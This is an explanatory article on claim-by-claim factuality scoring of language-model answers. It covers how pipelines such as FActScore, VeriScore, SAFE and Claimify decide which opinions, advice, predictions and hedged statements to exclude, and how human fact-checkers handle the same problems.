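# Excluding unverifiable, subjective and forward-looking content from factuality scoring

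## How claim-by-claim factuality scoring works

Automatic factuality scoring uses software to estimate how much of what a language model writes is true. For long answers, most methods follow a procedure called decompose-then-verify. A program splits the answer into claims, short declarative statements that can be checked one at a time. It then looks for evidence on each claim and reports the share that the evidence supports. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant approach in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, though they argue for a different one.

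Many of the programs discard part of the answer before they check anything. They remove opinions, advice, predictions, hedged statements and value judgements, which they treat as claims no evidence could settle. This step is called exclusion, and excluded content counts neither for nor against the answer. A score of 95% may therefore describe only a fraction of the text, and which fraction depends on the program's criteria for exclusion.

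### From a sentence to a score

Sentences are a poor unit for fact-checking because they often contain several claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Giving such a sentence a single verdict means ignoring one kind or the other.

Suppose an answer about Marie Curie contains the sentence "She moved to Paris in 1891 and later won two Nobel Prizes." An extractor, which is a prompted language model, splits it into one claim about the move and another about the prizes. Each claim must make sense on its own, so "she" becomes "Marie Curie"; otherwise, a search could return passages about other people. A search engine or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia supplies relevant passages. A verifier, usually also a language model, checks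 the claim against the passages and labels it supported or unsupported. The answer's score is the share of its claims labeled supported, and a model's score is the average over its answers.

The four scoring methods in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) all fit this outline but differ in how finely they split text, where they look for evidence and how they verify claims. Methods also make claims self-contained (decontextualization) in different ways. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) does this during extraction. Its extractor works on one marked sentence at a time, but also sees the question, up to three sentences before and one after, and uses this context to fill in names. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) has the verifier judge each small claim together with its context.

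Scoring an answer this way takes many steps. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VERIFASTSCORE* that an average answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, so the VeriScore pipeline makes 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier, which take about 100 seconds in total. They trained a single small model to extract and verify claims in one pass, which cut the time to less than a sixth.

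Companies that build models also use this procedure. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3, an earlier OpenAI model, listed every factual claim in an answer that was relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on this test. The listing step already excludes some content, because anything o3 does not classify as a factual claim is never checked or counted in the error rate per claim.

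### FActScore and the assumption behind it

Work on claim-by-claim scoring usually starts from FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI) for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, starting from a machine-made draft. Other annotators checked every fact against English Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the proportion of atomic facts that the knowledge source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answered. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Because the human work cost about four dollars per biography, Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator, and its best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human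 score.

The definition rests on three stated assumptions: whether the source supports a given fact is not open to reasonable dispute, every fact counts equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The first matters most here because it leaves no room for statements that evidence cannot settle. Biographies were chosen for this reason. The paper describes them as objective and specific, whereas other kinds of text may be debatable or vague, and nearly every sentence in a short biography does state a fact, such as a birth date, a film or a prize.

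Even so, the assumption did not always hold. The prompt for the splitting step includes an example sentence about a "successful producer and engineer" who has worked with Willie Nelson, Taylor Swift and others. The sentence is split into ten atomic facts, the first of which is "He is successful." Annotators were instructed to label unverifiable facts "Not-supported", the same label used for facts that Wikipedia contradicts. For example, under their guide, the claim that a man is "known for his friendly and down-to-earth personality" is not supported unless Wikipedia has something similar about his character. The guide is more lenient about a claim that a certain film was an actor's breakthrough, which counts as supported if the film was at least one of the important ones in the actor's career.

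Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI and classed five (16.7%) as subjective. One was a tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, whose achievements "will surely prove to be as heroic" as those of his characters. Wikipedia quoted a journalist saying this, but PerplexityAI copied the words without the quotation marks and so presented the journalist's opinion as its own assertion. Subjective facts also made up 21% of the cases in which two annotators disagreed about a label. The sample of errors is small and comes from one system, but the texts are biographies, a genre that Min and colleagues chose in order to avoid subjective facts. They conclude that FActScore is not applicable where facts are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable".

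Annotators could also mark a fact "Irrelevant", for instance when it elaborated on something false. Such facts were meant to be removed from the biography without being checked, but they still counted in the score. The published percentages can be reproduced only with irrelevant facts in the denominator; without them, PerplexityAI would have scored roughly 85% instead of 71.5%.

### What to do with a sentence that evidence cannot settle

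Most people do not ask chatbots for biographies. A homeowner who asks about heating might get an answer with these three sentences in it:

- "A heat pump is the smartest upgrade you can make to an old house."
- "Get at least three quotes before you choose an installer."
- "Prices will fall sharply by 2035."

The opinion in the first is neither true nor false, at least until someone specifies what "smartest" means. The advice in the second is an instruction, so it isn't true or false either, though an extractor that must return declarative statements may turn it into one ("Homeowners should get at least three quotes"). The prediction will turn out to be true or false, but no search can establish which today. A pipeline modeled on FActScore would still send all three to the verifier, and the resulting labels may be misleading. A search on the advice will probably find pages that give the same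 advice, and a lenient verifier might then mark it as supported, which would measure how common the view is on the web. A strict verifier would mark it as unsupported, penalizing the answer for a sensible recommendation.

Song and colleagues built VeriScore in response to this. They argue that FActScore and its successor SAFE can penalise models unfairly because they extract everything. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims through Google Search. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on a wider range of texts, the output included "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". No web search will confirm either claim, but neither is a factual error in any useful sense.

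A scorer can treat an opinion, a piece of advice or a forecast in three ways. It can count the sentence as unsupported, as the FActScore guide does. The scorer then need not decide what is checkable, and a model cannot pad its answers with vague praise without lowering its score. But the score mixes falsehood with opinion, and it falls when a user asks for advice and gets it. The scorer can instead exclude the sentence. VeriScore leaves out advice, subjective opinions and fiction, among other things. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) filters out subjective comments and imperatives, then checks whole sentences, breaking up only the complicated ones. Exclusion keeps opinion out of the error count, but in practice a prompted model has to decide what to exclude, and any claim it wrongly excludes goes unchecked. Finally, the scorer can keep the sentence and assess it by another standard,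 such as whether the reasons for the advice are sound or whether the forecast comes true.

The case against the first option is stronger because the "unsupported" label already mixes contradicted claims with inconclusive ones. VeriScore's verification step originally had separate labels for claims that the search results contradict and claims on which they are inconclusive. Three annotators applied the labels to 320 claims, all of which the extractor had treated as verifiable, and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% inconclusive. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the two groups into a single "unsupported" label. Most of the claims that a VeriScore-style metric counts against a model are therefore ones that ten search snippets did not settle, and adding opinions and advice would make the score even harder to interpret as a measure of error.

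### Precision, recall and F1@K

The rest is arithmetic. Let C be the number of claims that the extractor takes from an answer, and S the number of those that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

P = S / C

which for a single answer is the same ratio as FActScore. (The VeriScore preprint prints the definition of S with a stray factor of 1/|C|, which would divide by the number of claims twice. Its text calls S a number of claims, and a plain count is what the formulas need.)

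Precision alone rewards saying little. A model that states one safe fact and stops has a precision of 1, and Min and colleagues warned of this and recommended that anyone who reports FActScore also report how often the model declines and how many facts it gives. Song and colleagues instead adopt a combined score from SAFE. It adds a recall term,

R = min(S / K, 1)

where K is the number of supported claims at which an answer earns full recall. The two terms then combine as a harmonic mean:

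F1@K = 2PR / (P + R) if S is greater than 0, and 0 if S is 0.

For example, with 20 supported claims out of 25 and a K of 26, precision is 0.80, recall is 0.77 and F1@K is 0.78. When S does not exceed K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (C + K). Counting a sentence as unsupported therefore adds to C and lowers the score, while excluding it leaves both S and C unchanged.

Song and colleagues set K separately for each domain, as the median number of claims extracted from the answers of all the models under test. K was 26 for biographies, 21 for lay questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", 11 for ordinary requests that ChatGPT users had shared, and 1 for short stories, although the stories were the longest texts in the collection. K therefore depends on the extractor as well as on the models. An extractor that discards more content will tend to lower both C and K, and F1@K figures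 from different extractors, or from different groups of models, are not directly comparable. The formula also varies. Rajendhran and colleagues compute recall from the number of extracted claims, as C / K, so unsupported claims count towards it.

The recall term also favours longer answers. On questions that need only a brief reply, where K was 4, GPT-4o had a slightly larger share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku, 74.7% against 72.7%. It still scored lower, partly because it averaged 3.4 claims per answer to Haiku's 5.5. Any K supported claims give full recall, even if the answer omits important information. Min and colleagues print a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. An answer like that would reach full recall if it had enough correct detail about her parents. Chen and colleagues instead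 use "recall" to mean whether an answer contains the information that a complete one should, and they measure it against a list of required content for each question.

If an answer consists entirely of advice and the extractor extracts no claims from it, C is zero and precision is undefined. F1@K is 0 because S is also zero, so the answer gets the same score as one in which every claim failed verification.

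## What makes a statement checkable

An answer full of advice scores zero only because the scoring method defines checkable statements in a way that excludes advice. Researchers have published several definitions, and they don't all classify the same sentences as checkable.

### Three definitions

VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, takes its definition of a verifiable claim from linguistics. Such a claim describes a single event or state, with the modifiers (a time, a place, a relative clause) that a reader needs to identify it in the real world. An event is a change of state, as in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993", and a state is a condition that holds, as in "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA". The modifiers matter because "The company opened in 1993" describes an event, but a reader can't check it without knowing which company.

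The definition alone cannot keep opinions out, however, because "Westborough is a charming town" has the same grammar as the example of a state. Song and colleagues therefore add a list of content for the extractor to ignore. They call their definition a working one and give an example that is hard to fit to it, the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. They cannot tell whether this describes a single state of solidifying or an event plus two states. One of those states would be his standing among the world's best, which is as much a judgment as a description.

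*AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a language model helps people label factual claims, mainly in political speeches. It instead counts a statement as verifiable if the statement gives enough specific information to guide a fact-checker. "Birmingham is small" does not, because it leaves the standard of smallness open. "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is more specific, and adding "in population size" makes clear which two numbers to find. Checkability therefore comes in degrees, and the cut-off is a matter of judgement. Annotators could answer "maybe" and then say whether the sentence leaned towards fact or opinion. When the two experts disagreed, they debated the sentence until they agreed on a label.

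Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, follow Ni and colleagues in defining a factual claim as one that "can be objectively verified as true or false". Microsoft's extractor Claimify uses this definition. Both papers also want enough detail for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for, so their definitions are nearly the same, but they treat statements about the future differently. Ni and colleagues list specific predictions and pledges as a category of fact, and count a governor's "We are finally going to fix the darn roads" as verifiable. Metropolitansky and Larson give speculation about the future as an example of content without verifiable claims, and Claimify cut the remark that some organisms "may not survive much longer" from a sentence about threats to them. All the speculations they cite are vague, so it is unclear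 how they would treat a precise forecast. The shared definition does not resolve this because it does not specify when verification has to be possible.

### In principle, in practice, and worth the effort

Metropolitansky and Larson told their annotators not to look for evidence and to ask only whether a sentence "has the potential to be objectively verified", meaning that it is checkable in principle. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, needed a stricter test for its daily work. Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, developed its scheme for spotting claims in political television. They exclude "I woke up at 7am today" because the public has no access to the evidence, even though the sentence is specific and either true or false. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) describes a collection of COVID-19 tweets with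 a looser rule, under which personal testimony can verify a claim. Someone's account of their own symptoms could therefore count as a claim in the tweet dataset but not in Full Fact's.

VeriScore extracts claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false, but it checks each claim against only ten search results. One claim in its test set was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. A historian could probably settle this, but no search snippet mentioned the era and the stuffed tigers together, so the claim was labeled unsupported. Another claim was that a systematic review on sex differences and nicotine appeared in a particular journal in 2019. Annotators found it inconclusive because it did not specify which review. By AFaCTA's standard, the extractor should arguably have dropped this claim because it lacked detail.

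Only the claims that the extractor keeps can lower the score. If a search finds equally little about two claims, one can still lower the score while the other is ignored, because the extractor kept the first and dropped the second.

Check-worthiness is separate from checkability. ClaimBuster, an early tool for finding claims in American presidential debates, defined a claim as a sentence whose truth or falsity the general public would want to know. Majer and Šnajder hold that a claim merits fact-checking only if it is both factual and of interest to society. The datasets they compare use different criteria for that interest, including public curiosity and relevance to corporate greenwashing. Ni and colleagues show that a statement can be verifiable without being check-worthy, and the reverse. In one dataset, a tweet reporting that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown is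 labelled "not check-worthy", though anyone could verify it. A tweet accusing Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to scare people is labelled "check-worthy", even though Ni and colleagues consider its claim about motives impossible to establish with objective evidence.

When scoring the factuality of a whole answer, checkability is the only test a statement needs to pass to be included, since an error in an unimportant sentence is still an error. Even so, people also select claims by importance. Song and colleagues criticize SAFE for extracting trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". That claim is checkable and true, and the reason for dropping it is that it is unimportant.

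### Opinions that contain facts

"Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" is a false factual claim. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the speaker instead says "I believe Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID". This reports a state of mind, which nobody else can inspect, but it also makes the medical claim, slightly less forcefully. Some datasets exclude every opinion, so they would leave this sentence out. Ni and colleagues consider this bad practice because a false claim can do harm with or without "I believe". They seem right about this case, and it suggests testing such sentences by deleting the preface and seeing whether the remainder is checkable. "I believe the tax is unjust" fails this test because "The tax is unjust" is still an opinion.

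Ni and colleagues' other example, "MIT is one of the best universities in the world", is harder to classify because it may express admiration or assert something that league tables and surveys could confirm. They class it as verifiable, but grant that a version naming the QS ranking would be more so. However, the two versions make different claims. The QS ranking weighs criteria that its compilers chose, and a person could accept every number in it and still deny that MIT is among the best places to study. Checking the ranking confirms MIT's position in it, but whether that also verifies the original sentence depends on what the writer meant by "best", which is unclear from the sentence.

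Many opinions also contain a checkable fact. For example, a governor who thanks "my wife of 34 years, First Lady Rose Dunleavy" also gives his wife's name and the length of their marriage. Ni and colleagues label such sentences as factual claims if the speaker states the fact explicitly. "The pizza is delicious" implies that pizza is food, but this doesn't make it a factual claim because the speaker never says so.

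Ni and colleagues label whole sentences, so they don't have to separate checkable from uncheckable content within a sentence, but an extractor does. Claimify rewrites a sentence about neutron stars spinning at "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second" to keep only the number, which loses nothing a fact-checker would want. Other cuts remove meaning that matters. Under Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines for annotators, a sentence describing John Smith as "playing a pivotal role in Project Green" contains the claim that he "played a role" in it. If Smith attended two meetings, the original sentence is badly misleading, but the reduced claim is true. "Pivotal" is vague but still has meaning, and a factuality score can miss this kind of exaggeration when the word is removed.

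### Predictions

No search today can settle the forecast about heat pump prices, but the forecast may already be true or false. Philosophers have argued about such statements since Aristotle considered the claim that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Some hold that a statement about an open future has no truth value until the event settles it, while others hold that it is already true or false and people have to wait to find out which. Factuality scoring does not depend on which view is right, because on either view the prediction cannot be checked now but may be checkable later.

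A forecast can eventually be checked if its wording is specific enough. Anyone with the price data will be able to settle "The average installed price of a heat pump in Britain will be below £8,000 in December 2035" in January 2036. "Heat pumps will become far more affordable in the coming years" has no deadline and sets no threshold for "far more affordable". Its problem is vagueness, as with "Birmingham is small", rather than the future tense. Ni and colleagues are consistent in admitting specific predictions, but they stretch the point when they admit "I promised that our roads would be the envy of the nation" because someone could compare the roads with those of other states. That comparison might show that the roads are good, but not that anyone envies them.

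Checkers must also decide which evidence counts. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), the American fact-checking site bases its rulings on the information available when the speaker made the statement. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) similarly list evidence published after the claim among the flaws of earlier fact-checking datasets. Excluding later evidence protects a speaker whose figures were correct at the time. For a forecast, it also excludes the outcome, so a checker can only ask whether the evidence available when the forecast was made supported it. That is a reasonable question, but a well-supported forecast can still turn out wrong, and even a wild guess can come true. A pipeline that searches the live web without a cut-off date does not consistently judge forecasts by either the earlier evidence or the outcome. It would find nothing conclusive about a 2024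 prediction of a 2025 election result if it ran in 2024, but would find the result if it ran in 2026.

Some statements about the future can be checked now because they depend almost entirely on present facts. The Observatory's *How We Observe*, a statement of method from fact-checkers at the University of Wisconsin, gives "If we pass this bill, our children will no longer learn cursive in school" as an example of a claim they would check. They can read the bill before the vote to see whether it would have that effect.

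### Hedges

In September 2009, Barack Obama told an interviewer that "Mathematically, the White Sox can still get in the playoffs," and PolitiFact rated this True. Nobody could have rated "The White Sox will get in the playoffs" then, but the standings and remaining games showed whether they still could. The hedge "mathematically" made the statement checkable by specifying the kind of possibility Obama meant.

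Most hedges are less explicit. "This supplement could cause liver damage" might mean only that nothing rules it out, which is true of so many substances that the sentence would tell readers very little. It might mean that there is some evidence of harm, such as case reports or a trial, which a search can check for. Or the writer might think, without being sure, that the supplement does cause liver damage. In that case "could" works like "I believe", and the claim to check is that the supplement causes liver damage.

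Readers of medical writing usually assume that its claims are based on evidence. "Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding" reports a known side effect, and an answer that named a side effect the drug does not have would contain a factual error, whether it said "causes" or "can cause". The same goes for false alarms. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues use "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" as an example of a causal claim for fact-checkers. Changing "causes" to "could cause" makes the sentence more cautious but no better supported, and a worried parent may react to both versions in the same way.

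Metropolitansky and Larson class "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as speculation. They have a good case for excluding it, but the problem is the vague word "advancements", which covers anything from a new antibiotic to a better appointment system. A rule that excluded every sentence containing "could" or "can" would also discard the warning about ibuprofen.

### Advice and value judgements

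Anyone who gives the instruction "Take ibuprofen" in good faith relies on some factual claims, for instance that ibuprofen relieves this kind of pain and is reasonably safe for this patient. The advice can be restated as "If you want to relieve your headache, ibuprofen is an effective way to do it", and clinical trials provide evidence about that claim. They don't determine whether relief is worth a small risk to the stomach, which is for the patient to decide.

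The factual claim implied by an instruction can be the most important one in the answer. Health agencies advise against ibuprofen for dengue fever because it raises the risk of bleeding. An answer that recommends it to a dengue patient contains a dangerous mistake, but an extractor that skips all instructions will never send that mistake to the verifier.

There is still a reasonable argument for skipping recommendations. The answer never stated the means-end claim, so an extractor can supply it only by guessing, and may get wrong whether the ibuprofen was for pain, fever or swelling. By the standard that Ni and colleagues apply to the pizza, "Take ibuprofen" presents a fact only if the answer adds an explanation such as "which reduces inflammation". Advice can also be hard to recognise. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which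 could be a recommendation to businesses or a report of what some company has done. The line that introduces the list would make this clear, but in a long list it may fall outside the few sentences of context that the extractor is given.

Advice has a factual side, but a pure value judgement such as "It is wrong to lie to patients" may have none. Expressivists hold that such sentences voice an attitude, much as booing does, and in the simplest version of the theory they are neither true nor false. If that is right, a scorer that excludes them omits no errors. Moral realists hold that they are true or false like any other sentence. A search still could not settle them because, as with advice, it would only show how common a view is. But if realism is right and a scorer excludes value judgements, an answer could defend something monstrous, and so say many false things, without losing any factual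 precision. Both theories support keeping value judgements away from a verifier that works by searching the web.

Ordinary prose often mixes a value judgement and a factual claim in one phrase. One governor called a COVID-19 vaccination plan an "un-American, outrageous breach of our federal law". "Outrageous" is a value judgement, but a court can rule on whether something breaches federal law. The experts who worked with Ni and colleagues leaned towards calling the sentence unverifiable, because the governor had cited no provision and people interpret the law differently.

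### Statements about what someone else said

Attributing a prediction, opinion or value judgement to someone makes the sentence checkable, because it is now about what that person or organisation said. "Prices will fall by 2035" concerns the future, but a search can confirm "The agency predicts that prices will fall by 2035" today if the agency has published that prediction. Similarly, a reader can verify that a particular critic called a film dull, though not that the film is dull. The prompt that Ni and colleagues wrote for AFaCTA counts citing another person's words as verifiable.

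Konstantinovskiy and colleagues illustrate their category of predictions with a speaker's claim that the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, had projected that school funding would be 5% lower in real terms by 2019 as a result of government policies. When the programme aired, a fact-checker could confirm what the institute had said, but could not check the size of the cut until the 2019 figures were available. Even then, people might still dispute the role of government policy.

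A "supported" verdict on an attributed claim means only that the source made the claim. "A wellness blog says that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" may be accurate and still leave a reader worse informed. The opposite mistake is to drop the attribution, as PerplexityAI did with the tribute to Chadwick Boseman.

It can also be unclear how far an attribution extends. One answer in Metropolitansky and Larson's data opened with "According to CNN", followed by claims that solar power is among the most promising ways to tackle climate change and could dominate the American grid within as little as ten years. Claimify could not resolve whether the forecast came from CNN or the writer, or when the ten years began, so it discarded the whole sentence, including a part about greenhouse gas emissions that a search could have checked.

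### How human fact-checkers choose

Professional fact-checkers faced these problems before anyone scored language models. Adair lists five questions that PolitiFact's staff asked when choosing statements:

- whether the statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable"
- whether it leaves a misleading impression
- whether it is significant
- whether others are likely to repeat it
- whether a typical person would wonder if it is true

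Only the question about a verifiable fact concerns checkability, and the others concern whether a statement is worth checking. PolitiFact did not check opinions, allowed politicians some hyperbole, and tracked campaign promises on separate meters instead of rating them true or false. It has since revised its principles considerably, as Holan explains in *PolitiFact's fact-checking methodology*. Check Your Fact's *Our Methodology* similarly excludes opinions and ambiguous wording. Journalists can follow such rules because they choose a handful of statements and may skip any doubtful one. A scorer cannot be so selective, since its result should describe the whole answer.

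PolitiFact also applied its rule loosely. It gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to Rick Perry's statement that Obama "is a socialist" and to Dick Cheney's statement that Obama did not want to admit the country was at war. The verdict on Perry's statement depends on how socialism is defined. Cheney's statement is about what Obama wanted, and Ni and colleagues treat claims about political motives as unverifiable.

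Full Fact tried to replace case-by-case judgement with a fixed scheme. It had once defined a claim as "an assertion about the world that can be checked", but this proved too loose as volunteers collected more examples. In an early replacement, annotators marked some claims as trivial, but that turned out to be a political judgement. Some readers thought "The NHS is there for everyone" was trivial, while others read it as a statement about legal entitlements. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues settled on seven categories: personal experience, quantities in the past or present, correlation or causation, current laws or rules, predictions, other claims, and sentences that are not claims. Eighty volunteers then sorted sentences from British political television into these categories.

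To train a classifier, the team had to reduce the seven categories to "claim" and "not a claim", and considered two ways to do it. One counted only quantities as claims and left predictions out altogether. The other counted quantities, predictions, causal statements and laws as claims. The team chose the broader grouping, although annotators agreed less well on it, because Full Fact's staff did not want to miss anything they might need to check. So a scheme that working fact-checkers helped to design treats predictions as checkable, while many automatic scorers do not. However, its only example of a prediction is the attributed one about school funding, which makes it a weaker precedent.

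The same grouping counts "other claims" as non-claims, although these include quotations, voting records and poll results, which a fact-checker could look up in minutes. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues explain that annotators often disagreed about this category and that Full Fact seldom writes about such claims. The second reason concerns check-worthiness, which the team had meant to keep separate from their definition.

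Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They attribute both habits to an assumption that facts are unambiguous and leave no room for real political disagreement. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replies that they overgeneralise, partly because their sample included organisations that do not check facts regularly, and she presents a study in which fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answers that agreement does not prove accuracy, since fact-checkers could agree because they share political biases. He adds that she ignores the difference between verifiable facts and claims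 about the future or about contestable causes.

Later evidence strengthens Amazeen's finding. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, compared verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact and, after some adjustment, found one conflict among 749 matching claims. This makes it hard to argue that verdicts are arbitrary. It does less to answer Uscinski's point about predictions, because two organisations can give the same premature rating to a claim about an event that has not happened. The comparison also covers only claims that both sites chose to check, and their selection rules should have removed many of the doubtful cases.

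Decompose-then-verify partly answers the objections of Uscinski and Butler. Splitting a sentence into claims addresses their complaint about compound statements, and a pipeline that excludes predictions no longer rates events that have yet to occur. However, contestable claims about causes and trends remain. VeriScore's extractor accepted "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape" as a verifiable claim, though economists could disagree about it. The verifier marked it as unsupported, so it counts the same as a wrong date in the score.

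## What published pipelines keep and discard

In practice, a pipeline's definition of a checkable claim is set by the instructions in its prompt, which tell a language model what to extract. Several research groups have published their full prompts, which show what they intended the model to leave out, though models do not always comply. Some pipelines split the text into claims and then discard the unwanted ones, while others discard unwanted sentences before splitting the rest.

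### Filtering by relevance

Song and colleagues describe and criticise SAFE's three steps. A model first breaks every sentence into claims, using FActScore's biography prompt with a short task description added. It then rewrites each claim to replace pronouns and other vague references. Finally, it labels each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question, and SAFE discards the irrelevant ones.

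Relevance is a different test from verifiability. In an example from the SAFE paper, an answer about the Eiffel Tower includes the sentence "The Nile River is in Egypt," which is true and easy to verify, but SAFE would discard it as irrelevant. SAFE has no rule for removing "The Eiffel Tower is the most romantic place in Paris," which is relevant but which no search could settle.

When Song and colleagues ran all three steps on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant. One of these gave the construction dates of Castello Maniace in Sicily, in response to a question about how castles looked when fully furnished and which were especially beautiful. The dates are unrelated to furniture, but the answer offered this castle as a beautiful one, and a wrong date would have been an error. The other 42% were tautologies or not claims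 at all, so the check also removed some content that SAFE should not have extracted.

To save time and money, Song and colleagues left this check out when they asked annotators to compare SAFE's claims with VeriScore's. With GPT-4, the revision and relevance prompts cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the text to be checked. The claims "I am 1000% better" and the one about the grandfather's TV therefore come from a shortened version of SAFE, and the full version might have removed them.

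A pipeline can also exclude content without a rule for it. Neither SAFE nor DnD, the extraction method behind DnDScore, has instructions for sentences that contain no factual claim. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran both, the model sometimes returned no claims, and the format of these responses varied. They treated these cases as sentences without factual claims. What SAFE excludes therefore depends partly on the model used, and a newer model could give different scores with the same prompt.

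In OpenAI's factuality test for GPT-5, o3 listed only factual claims that were relevant to the prompt. The test could therefore miss a false aside that o3 classified as irrelevant.

### Sorting claims into categories

Factcheck-GPT is a system for finding and correcting errors in chatbot answers. Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), who describe it in *Factcheck-Bench*, split an answer into claims, rewrite each so that it makes sense on its own, and then sort the claims into four categories:

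- factual claims
- opinions
- "not a claim", which covers questions, exclamations and imperatives
- other, such as "As a language model, I cannot..."

Only factual claims can go on to the search for evidence. The system splits sentences into claims before sorting them, so sentences that mix fact and opinion cause less trouble. For example, "The museum, which is well worth a visit, opened in 1902" yields one factual claim and one opinion.

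Splitting an answer into claims before sorting them can remove hedges. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an answer says it is "generally thought" that the Milky Way produces about one new star a year, and ChatGPT drops "generally thought" when it extracts the claim. If the estimate is wrong, the extracted claim is false, but the original sentence could still be accurate because it only reports a common estimate.

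The human annotators who built the benchmark also decided whether each claim was worth checking. Their guidelines exclude obvious facts, such as the sun rising in the east, and treat facts with no public evidence, such as personal experiences, as uncheckable. Of the benchmark's 678 claims, annotators set aside 16 opinions and one non-claim and marked the other 661 as worth checking, so the rule about obvious facts seems to have had no effect.

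Much of the exclusion happened before anyone classified a claim. Wang and colleagues looked for answers dense with facts and likely to contain errors, so that 97% is a poor guide to ordinary answers. They also removed 16 of the 110 answers they had begun to annotate, including seven that described procedures and six that responded to non-factual questions, which had no standard correct answer. They acknowledge that users need such answers verified too, but say that current pipelines cannot do it.

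In its last step, Factcheck-GPT reassembles the answer from the true claims, the corrected claims and the statements it had set aside, which it leaves unchanged. A corrected answer can therefore contain bad advice that the system never checked.

The guidelines do not mention predictions. "Prices will fall sharply by 2035" is not a question, an exclamation or an imperative, so an annotator or model has to label it either a factual claim or an opinion. That label determines whether the system looks for evidence.

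### A list of exclusions in one prompt

VeriScore uses a single prompt to decide whether a sentence is checkable and split it into self-contained claims. For each sentence, the model returns either a list of claims or "No verifiable claim." When the text answers a question, the prompt includes an instruction not to extract claims from the question itself.

The prompt lists the content to leave out: stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, subjective statements, suggestions, advice, instructions "and other such content". It also instructs the model to focus on named entities and numbers. In one worked example, the basketball player Kevin Garnett says "you can't get your youth back", and the writer adds that he meant it and that NBA history might have been different had he played elsewhere. The example extracts only the claim that Garnett said those words. In another, someone comes home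 to find her fiancé arguing with his sister over wedding cake samples. The account is specific, but the correct output is "No verifiable claim" because it is a personal experience.

The list does not name forecasts. Its examples of a hypothetical are "would be" and the subjunctive, which do not cover a plain statement that prices will fall by 2035. A model could reasonably extract the forecast or drop it as "other such content". The prompt does not mention "may" or "could" either, so it does not directly cover a warning that a supplement could damage the liver.

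The prompt also allows vague descriptions. In one worked example, the claims extracted from a sentence about the sweet potato's "large, starchy, sweet-tasting tuberous roots" include "Sweet potatoes' roots are large." Like "Birmingham is small", which Ni and colleagues consider unverifiable, this claim gives no standard of size. It will probably pass anyway, because the description is conventional and a search is likely to find encyclopedias that also call the roots large.

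The free version of VeriScore extracts claims with a smaller model, Mistral-7B, which Song and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-4's extractions. They first randomly discarded half of the examples in which GPT-4 had found no verifiable claim. Such examples made up 32% of the final 99,592 examples, and would have made up about 48% without this step. The smaller model was therefore trained on data in which exclusion was rarer than in GPT-4's own output, which could make it more likely to extract doubtful claims, although Song and colleagues judged the two models' extractions to be of similar quality.

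### Dropping, trimming or keeping a sentence

Claimify has three stages, Selection, Disambiguation and Decomposition, each with its own prompt. In Selection, the model reads a sentence along with the question and the surrounding text. It drops the sentence if nothing in it is verifiable, rewrites it if only part is verifiable, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Truth and relevance do not matter under this prompt, so Selection should keep the sentence about the Nile, which SAFE would discard.

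Metropolitansky and Larson publish examples of these decisions with extracts from the model's reasoning. Claimify dropped a sentence about regenerative medicine, "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan". In the model's reasoning, the word "could" was a sign of speculation. Claimify also dropped a travel tip about using public transport because it was a recommendation. It dropped a sentence saying that many archaeological discoveries had changed our understanding of history, partly because it was broad and partly because it only introduced the examples that followed.

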